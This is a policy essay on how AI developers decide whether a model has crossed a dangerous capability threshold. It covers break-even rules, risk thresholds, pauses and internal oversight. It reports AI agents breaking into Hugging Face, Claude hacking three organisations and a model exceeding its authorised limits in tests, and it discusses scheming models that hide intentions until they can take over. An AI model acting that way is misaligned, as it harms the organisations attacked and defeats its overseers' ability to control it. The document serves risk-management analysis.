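Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, defends this view in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He thinks capabilities grow continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times, so no single moment will divide Before from After. In his view, developers face a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, and can see which alignment methods keep working as models grow. Society also gets stronger AI systems to defend itself. He does not expect a method to work one day and fail completely after one more short training run.

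Aviation offers a precedent for approving a technology in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. Test flights before certification might number about a thousand, too few to show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole lifetime. Regulators can instead ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use the evidence from those months to assess the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the size of each stage depends on the safe operation so far.

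This is a good argument for releasing one model in stages, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group first. The argument is weaker for moving on to the next model, because the A320 stayed much the same while its fleet grew, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within three months. If a model's weights become public, the developer can no longer release it in stages.

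The philosopher Carlsmith takes a position between Barak's and the book's. In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that AI systems could do much of the research on aligning their successors, and that people can check a good deal of this research by experiment. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely but that failure is also plausible, partly because developers may not allow enough time. In his view, experience lowers *p* only if someone slows down enough to use it.

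Barak's opponents doubt that the lessons would transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. One of them supposes that models above a certain capability level can reliably hide bad intentions, but could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only scheming models below the first level, and would have to hope that their methods kept working up to the second. Continuous progress doesn't solve this problem, because models could move from the first level to the second in small steps without researchers seeing anything wrong.

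### Smaller harms first

Barak also expects accidents of growing size well before anything kills everyone, which would give developers many chances to correct themselves. He argues that developers would get no warning only if models hid their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at everything else, and if each generation waited for a later one to act.

The events of 2026 support his view so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was limited, and OpenAI tightened its controls. Without such an incident, a company would probably have learned the same lesson later, from a more capable model.

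But smaller harms help only if developers address the cause. Some of Barak's critics say that developers patch each failure and leave the underlying problem alone. Barak accepts that people might explain the warnings away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". Warnings in one field also may not help in another. A company that had a year of contained break-ins would learn a lot about isolating its agents but very little about whether a novice could make a pathogen with its model's help.

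### Thresholds that come before the danger

Another reply is that *d*, the chance that a missed crossing leads to disaster, can be low because danger does not necessarily rise sharply at a threshold, contrary to the argument's premise. If a developer sets its threshold well below the dangerous level, a model just over it is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. For example, METR thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 might be over the threshold for AI research but posed little risk.

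An early threshold also gives the developer several chances to notice that its models have crossed it. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing a model that is past the threshold, and real danger begins only with the third such model. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all three tests fail is 0.8%. This argument is strongest for a developer that varies its tests from one model to the next, because varied tests are less likely to fail for the same reason.

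The risk also depends on the threshold. A model that reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold or OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is already dangerous without strong safeguards. If progress speeds up, a threshold that once gave a year's warning may give only a few months.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom has more recently disputed a different premise, that not taking the risk is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and says it is "not like playing Russian roulette". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which will kill everyone alive now unless something changes. If superintelligence could cure it, delay would also lead to deaths. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

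He still recommends pausing in many of his scenarios. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he calls his strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then wait briefly before fully deploying it. The pause would give them time for a threshold decision, but it would come after the dangerous model exists, when they already have to confine it.

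His result depends on counting only people who are already alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that he had left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, along with other important factors. Someone who also counts future generations would consider extinction a far greater loss and so accept far less risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent".

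Under Bostrom's argument, fifty independent decisions that each carry a 1% risk still add up to a 39% risk, but he compares that total with the deaths that waiting would cause. Even on his terms, a short delay that removes much of the risk can be worth it, because few people would lose the benefits of superintelligence by waiting a few months. The case for delay would be much weaker if developers learned nothing during it, since they would face the same risk at the end.

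## How to decide when a crossing cannot be ruled out

When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can go ahead, add safeguards, run more tests or stop. Each choice has drawbacks, and the developer has to choose before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

### The break-even rule

A simple rule compares expected costs. Let *P* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that acting would avoid if it has, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

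*P* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *P* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm is 500 units, a filter that costs 1 unit is worth applying if *P* is above 0.2%. Halting a training run at a cost of 100 units is worth it only if *P* is above 20%. The table gives the break-even probability for three sizes of harm.

| Action | Cost | Harm of 50 | Harm of 500 | Harm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
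| Short delay | 10 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Halt to training | 100 | Never | 20% | 2% |

In the earlier worked example, a model had a 5.3% chance of being over the threshold if the test came back clear and 67% if it raised an alarm. With a harm of 500, the developer should add the filter in both cases but halt only after an alarm. This is why precautionary designation is an easier decision when it requires filters than when it requires stopping a training run.

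*H* is the harm that the action would avoid, which may be much less than the total harm. A filter that stops only half the misuse has a break-even point of 0.4%. A halt avoids harm only if the developer uses the time to learn something or to build better defences.

The developer can often do better by testing the model first than by immediately halting or going ahead. Suppose *P* is 15%. Going ahead has an expected loss of 75 units, and halting has a loss of 100. The developer could instead delay briefly, with a loss of 10, to run a test that catches 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of other models. If it halted only after an alarm, its expected loss would be 45.5, made up of 10 for the delay, 20.5 for possible halts and 15 for missed crossings. This assumes that a good test exists and takes little time, which isn't true of a laboratory trial with novices.

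The result also depends on whose losses count. If a disaster would cause 500 units of loss to society but only 50 to the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, a developer that considers only its own interests will never find a halt worthwhile. Someone who fully agrees with that developer about the test results but thinks the harm could include human extinction might set *H* so high that even a tiny *P* justifies stopping.

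### Precautionary designation as a rule

A developer that adopts precautionary designation as a standing rule doesn't need to know *P* exactly. It applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024 and followed it when activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

The break-even rule supports using inexpensive safeguards when a crossing cannot be ruled out. When a model is close to a threshold, nobody can bring the chance of a crossing below 0.2%, so a filter that costs little is almost always worth having. Anthropic reports that it could implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost to the company.

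But the next level of safeguards might be far more demanding. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. If a developer has to stop whenever it can't meet such a standard, a precautionary designation would force it to stop. Applying the rule at a 5% chance of a crossing would then make sense only if the harm avoided were at least twenty times the loss from stopping.

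Precaution was also a poor way to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would convince governments and other companies to act. Instead, it was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. That uncertainty was enough reason for Anthropic to add filters to its own models, but it was a weak argument for imposing burdens on everyone else.

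### Risk thresholds in other industries

A developer could instead decide in advance how much risk it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

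Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This is stricter than the break-even rule. If a cost became grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, a developer facing a harm of 500 would have to halt, at a cost of 100, once *P* reached 2% instead of 20%.

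Even established industries disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The maximum acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An AI developer that accepted a 1% annual chance of such an accident would exceed the most permissive limit by a factor of 10,000.

When a crossing is in doubt, a risk threshold set before the developer sees the estimate prevents it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A risk threshold also lets the developer compare a cyberattack with a pathogen in the same unit, such as expected deaths. But risk estimates for AI are still unreliable, and a developer under commercial pressure may find it easier to lower its estimate than to make the system safer.

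Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. The developer could still have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests, if a risk estimate exceeded the risk threshold. That seems a sensible use for an uncertain estimate, since an overestimate would lead to unnecessary scrutiny instead of an unnecessary halt.

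The developer also has to decide what the limit covers. American space regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch dangers, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer with ten separate limits of 0.1% could meet every one while running a total risk of about 1%. If it counted only harm within a year, it could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists deciding which risks are acceptable as an unsolved problem.

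### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for frontier AI (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough) usually rests on one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous capability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A developer that can't rule out a crossing can no longer rely on the first claim, so it has to make a good case for its safeguards or for the model's behaviour before going ahead.

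The burden of proof determines whether a developer can continue when the evidence is inconclusive. If a rule requires action only after someone has shown that a model crossed a threshold, a developer with poor tests can continue. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it cannot continue with poor tests, so it has a reason to build better ones.

The standard of proof still reflects a judgement about losses. If a developer refuses to continue until the chance of a crossing is below 1%, and a halt means a loss of 100 units, it is acting as if the harm were at least 10,000. Someone who puts the harm at 500 would consider this standard twenty times too strict.

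In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, because it had found the lists too rigid. It calls for especially high standards of evidence for automated research, since AI systems may have done much of the analysis and might be able to manipulate it. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge.

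A safety case also has to cover models that the developer considers harmless. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework called for a safety case on the thresholds a model had reached. In practice, this meant the thresholds the company believed the model had reached, so a model wrongly judged to be below a threshold would have skipped the review. Anthropic's 2024 requirement avoided this gap, at least on paper, because the company also had to argue its case when it judged a model to be below a threshold.

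### The July 2026 proposal for common thresholds

A developer that writes its own threshold can also decide how to interpret doubt about whether a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base the minimum on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For example, if criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the annual harm is $200 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $600 million, so the model adds $400 million.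 A limited release with a tenth of the exposure would add $40 million.

In this approach, a model can be acceptable for a few vetted customers but not for the public, a distinction that a threshold based only on capability doesn't capture. But the result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for success rates, attack volumes and exposure as illustrative. For global cybercrime, they use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If the limit were $1 billion of added harm a year, a model would reach it by increasing cybercrime by 0.2% on the global estimate, but by 6% on the FBI figure.

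Anterola and colleagues' method gave different results in the three fields they examined. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum looks feasible. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In biology, they found too little evidence to defend any number. For automated AI research, they propose a minimum based on how far a model breaks the previous trend in AI progress, and they think it already covers the language used by all three companies.

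A common threshold would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by choosing a weaker definition, and outsiders could compare how two companies had handled the same doubt. Developers could still be unsure whether a particular model had crossed the threshold.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though they speak only for themselves. They examined five frameworks, written between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none dealt adequately with false clearances. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm but gave it no way to detect a missed crossing. The companies also wrote of models that "pose" a risk or "reach" a level when they could only mean models they had assessed as doing so.

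Collman and colleagues' larger complaint is that none of the frameworks had a process for estimating the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody had thought of, or a figure for how much risk the company would accept. They argue that a rough guess is better than no number, because others can criticise and improve it. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop. They suspect that AI companies avoid doing the same because an honest estimate would make them look reckless.

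The developers' best reply is that they now act on their uncertainty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all strengthened safeguards for models they could not show to be below a threshold. Anthropic's risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. As for numbers, Anthropic argues that the science of evaluation is too immature to say definitively whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a precise figure might give false reassurance.

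That reply works better for filters than for halts. A developer can justify a filter without estimating *P*, because almost any plausible value is high enough. But to decide whether to halt, it needs to know whether *P* is closer to 2% or 40%. A published range would at least show outsiders which it believed. Collman and colleagues consider an extinction-level disaster very likely if development continues, but their argument for stating a range doesn't depend on that view.

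### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

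A company could do much better by copying its competitors. If it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on each criterion, it would score 51%. The gain would be larger in risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined score would be 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would be only 28%, compared with a median of 17%. A developer could therefore improve its oversight by borrowing from others, but no company had a good answer to how much risk is too much.

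Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, not what the companies did, and gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. The scores therefore don't measure how safe the companies are. A company may take precautions it never wrote down, or break promises that earned it points. The scoring was also partly subjective, and the study predates Anthropic's version 3.0.

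Developers can fairly reply that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. The comparison with peers is harder to dismiss, because at least one AI company had already committed to each practice behind the 51% figure. Vague wording is also a problem. If a company says it "may consider" pausing, nobody can tell in advance what it will do, and this is more harmful when a crossing is in doubt than when the answer is clear.

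### Risk measured against competitors

Several companies judge their risk partly by comparison with competitors. They reason that one more release adds little danger if similar models are already available. In the break-even rule, a competitor's model reduces *H*, the harm a developer can avoid by stopping.

This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models that would together cause 500 units of harm if they have crossed the threshold, and each developer would lose 100 units by halting. If only one halts, attackers switch to the other's model, so the halt prevents only 50 units of harm. Halting alone is therefore not worthwhile, even for a developer that is certain of the crossing. If both halted, they would lose 200 units in total and prevent 500 units of harm if the models had crossed, so halting together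 would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing was above 40%.

Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken collectively. Koessler and colleagues describe the same danger when a company counts models it merely expects from its competitors, since each company could then act recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

Anthropic replies by citing the collective action problem, which it also gave as its reason for rewriting its policy. It adds that a careful developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 of the policy puts some limits on this argument. Anthropic must disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate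 oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These are useful checks on a company that might exaggerate how reckless its competitors are. They don't help in the two-developer example, where both companies are right about each other. Only an agreement or a law that binds both would make a joint halt possible.

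### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

A developer can also remove its doubt about a crossing by changing the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, which prompts more tests but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

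Anthropic made other changes in 2026. Its 2025 policy had listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off setting an exact threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one, less than three weeks after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and by September it was judging new models against the revised threshold. It also changed its definition for automated research.

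This suspicious timing has an innocent explanation. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model comes near it, so that is also when the developer will notice that the threshold was badly written. Anthropic said it made the 2024 change because the abilities described in the original threshold would not call for ASL-3. It has also added thresholds, one for AI research in its 2024 policy and one for helping state weapons programmes in a March 2025 update.

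Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or backs away from a commitment. Anthropic publishes such a record, so this criticism applies less to its changes than to unexplained ones. But a published reason doesn't show what the verdict would have been under the old wording. A developer could show this by reporting its next few verdicts under both definitions, which would take little extra work because most of the test results would be the same.

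### What Anthropic gave up on pausing

Anthropic's most disputed revision concerned pausing. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe a commitment to pause in the old policy. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic could always revise the policy.

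Version 3.0 replaced it with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
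- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether any are. Commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in such a race. A model could also become dangerous in biology without meeting the definition of "highly capable", and then neither promise would apply.

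Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have kept the old promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It now sets public goals instead and grades its own progress toward them.

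Some of those goals have produced results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match or beat all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. This improved its defences. But Anthropic chose goals it thought achievable, and they don't determine what it must do if achievable defences prove inadequate.

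According to thezvi, Anthropic's new approach is to make "reasonable-to-us arguments" and decide for itself that the benefits exceed the risks. He credits the company for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its commitment when it became inconvenient. That credit is fair, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure offers little protection. But a firm promise also gives employees and the public a definite standard to hold the company to, and Anthropic gave that up before the hardest cases arrived.

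In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed its next pretraining run, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that delays to the company's models had been costly. But Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence about the full cost of a pause, but it suggests that investors may not punish a short one as severely as companies fear.

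In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk from much stronger ones acceptable. If he is right, *H* will grow with each generation, and a halt will become worthwhile at a lower probability. A six-week delay at a time of Anthropic's choosing is weak evidence that it would accept a much longer one when a competitor was about to overtake it.

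## Practices inside the company that make stopping possible

A developer can conclude that it should stop and still carry on, because its staff have planned for nothing but the next training run. Arnold made this the main point of *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. He argued that unless an indefinite pause is a real option at every step, a company that plans to proceed carefully is in effect planning to build a dangerous system and cause a disaster.

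He meant this to apply to engineers as well as executives. An engineer who knows how to make models more capable can take that knowledge to a competitor, so the company needs its engineers to be ready to stop too.

### Why companies keep going

Arnold had worked as a manager, and much of his argument is about what happens to a team during a pause. If the manager tells people to stop working, they lose motivation. If the manager tells them to find something useful to do, they may keep making models more capable without supervision. Inventing new work for them takes attention the manager needs for the safety problem. Staff who don't know what would happen to them in a pause may also fear for their jobs and resist one before anyone proposes it. Arnold had seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations would be awkward.

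If researchers who disagree with a pause resign and join a less careful company, the first company slows down but the dangerous work continues elsewhere.

Token compliance is harder to see. Employees who don't believe in a danger may look for ways around the procedures, or meet the letter of a requirement while ignoring its purpose. Arnold conceded that engineers often have good reason to be cynical, since many security procedures achieve nothing. A developer that wants its staff to respect the important rules should therefore remove the useless ones.

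He also pointed readers to Scott Garrabrant's argument that nobody can trust a "yes" from a process that could never have produced a "no". Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is too dangerous to release. If a review approves 98% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones, its approval lowers that chance only to about 19%. If it approves 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, the chance falls to about 7%. Both reviews approve most models, so outsiders could easily mistake one for the other.

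### Aircraft carriers, hospitals and laboratories

Arnold compared AI companies with high reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work with very few serious failures. His main examples were nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied carriers at sea and found that even the most junior sailor on deck who saw a danger could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Arnold wanted a similar readiness from engineers.

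The research gives less support to the idea that an AI company could become equally reliable by copying such habits. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show which habits had produced those records. An aircraft carrier's crew also repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment it understands, whereas AI developers keep changing their models. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however well people run them, because the systems are so complex and leave so little time to intervene. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and he found more support for Perrow's.

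For hospitals, Arnold relied on a report from Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa. According to the report, Genesis greatly reduced its rate of serious safety events over eight years of changes to management and culture. Arnold didn't know how Genesis had defined the rate and wasn't sure he believed the figures, but he used them to argue that reform is slow even in hospitals, where mistakes are visible and everyone wants to prevent deaths. One hospital group's account of its own success is weak evidence of how long an AI company would need, but it is a reason to start the work before a dangerous model exists.

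His comparison with biological laboratories is more troubling, because a former laboratory worker told him that leaders usually argued for the lowest safety category they could justify and that staff did as little safety work as they could get away with. This was one person's account, but an AI developer that judges its own models has the same incentive. The precautionary designations of 2025 show that developers can resist it, at least when the higher category requires filters rather than a halt.

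Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks comparisons with mature industries can be misleading, because mature methods could take decades to develop for AI. He would have a company release its if-then commitments while they are still vague and improve them through use, like an early version of a product. Critics should then ask how often the company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. This is a good way to improve a filter or a test, but it is riskier when the commitment is to stop, because the company may be tempted to revise it just when stopping becomes expensive.

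### How the risk to Challenger came to seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape from a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had known for years about damage to the seals, although the design did not allow for any. When an early flight came back with some erosion, the engineers studied it, decided that there was enough safety margin and accepted it. Similar damage on later flights then looked familiar, and they gradually accepted more of it. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from their own standards because nothing terrible has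 followed.

She found that the managers and engineers had mostly followed their rules, and rejected the view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Some of the engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to prove it was safe.

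In early August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work because a model might be rated Critical. By late October, it was selling access, on ordinary paid plans, to a model it had rated Critical and promoted for reading invoices. OpenAI may have learned how to protect such models, or its staff may have become used to the rating. The releases fit either explanation, so to tell which is right, outsiders would need to know what result OpenAI had agreed beforehand would make it hold a model back.

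NASA had damaged seals to examine after each flight. An AI developer that wrongly clears a model may see nothing unusual, so it has even less warning that its standards have slipped.

### Criteria for stopping and starting again

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong. The objection is fair because the promise depends on a change of mind, not on any result that employees could point to.

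In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a much more definite rule for its models' activity during training and testing. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

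The 30-minute rule is workable partly because each pause is small. A team can stop one suspicious task without threatening a product launch or anyone's job. A rule for halting a whole training run is much harder to write because a false alarm could waste weeks of work, and the 30-minute rule shows little about how OpenAI would handle that decision.

A company also needs to say what would end a pause. The main temporary stops that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November differed in this respect.

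| Company | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Later, smaller-scale work under stricter controls | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place |
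| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | Other research and model releases | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Updates to Mythos and Fable | Better safeguards against misuse |

OpenAI's initial stop was broader than the table suggests. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI says it restarted the large training run only after the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can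 interrupt important work for several weeks. But OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, which made stopping easier to justify to its staff.

Anthropic had suffered a public failure too. On 30 July it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By late October, Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, but the break-ins may have made it easier to justify.

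Its delay has a planned end, however. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Someone who wants more time may then have to argue against a date that many teams have planned around. If Anthropic instead kept the run on hold until the model's defences passed specified tests, unfinished work would extend the pause automatically. That would be closer to the indefinite pause Arnold had in mind.

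Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when the work is ready. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages. The published dates don't rule this out, because a convenient gap between training runs would look the same from outside.

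Even a real delay may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project in which the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research continues while pretraining is paused. If the delay makes Anthropic's next model safer, it will mostly be because the company used the time to improve security and alignment.

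### Who decides and who can object

Naming a decision-maker prevents everyone from assuming that someone else has checked. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the final decision to company leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Both then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two arrangements leave much of the power with people who would have to explain a missed launch to investors.

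If an objection is only advice, leaders can leave it unanswered. A company can instead let an objection stop a release until a named person overrules it in writing. That person then has to give reasons, which the board can later compare with what happened. This still lets someone make the final decision, which is necessary because a chief executive who can be overruled by any committee may never release anything.

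The number of people needed to force a pause also affects how often dangerous models get through and how often safe ones are paused. Suppose three reviewers work independently, each with a 50% chance of noticing a serious problem and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model. If any one of them can force a pause, they pause 87.5% of the dangerous models and about 14% of the safe ones. If two have to agree, those figures fall to 50% and less than 1%. It therefore makes sense to let one person trigger a short pause, as on an aircraft carrier's deck, and to require wider agreement for a long one. Reviewers who share a manager or rely on the same test report are less independent, so adding more of them helps less than the calculation suggests.

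In the clearest case of an effective internal objection in 2026, KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns raised by its researchers. This is evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. But the researchers could point to tests in which the model had exceeded its authorised limits. Thiokol's engineers had a harder case to make because they had only a suspicion and incomplete data. An employee who thinks a capability test has missed something will often be in the same position as those engineers.

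### Review before internal use

A review held only before public release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Reviewing a model before internal deployment lets a developer restrict its tools, or decide that nobody should use it yet, before employees depend on it.

The review also has to cover work the company doesn't already consider dangerous, or it will miss failures the company didn't expect. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and left out some other training and testing in which models used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to every use of the model with tools.

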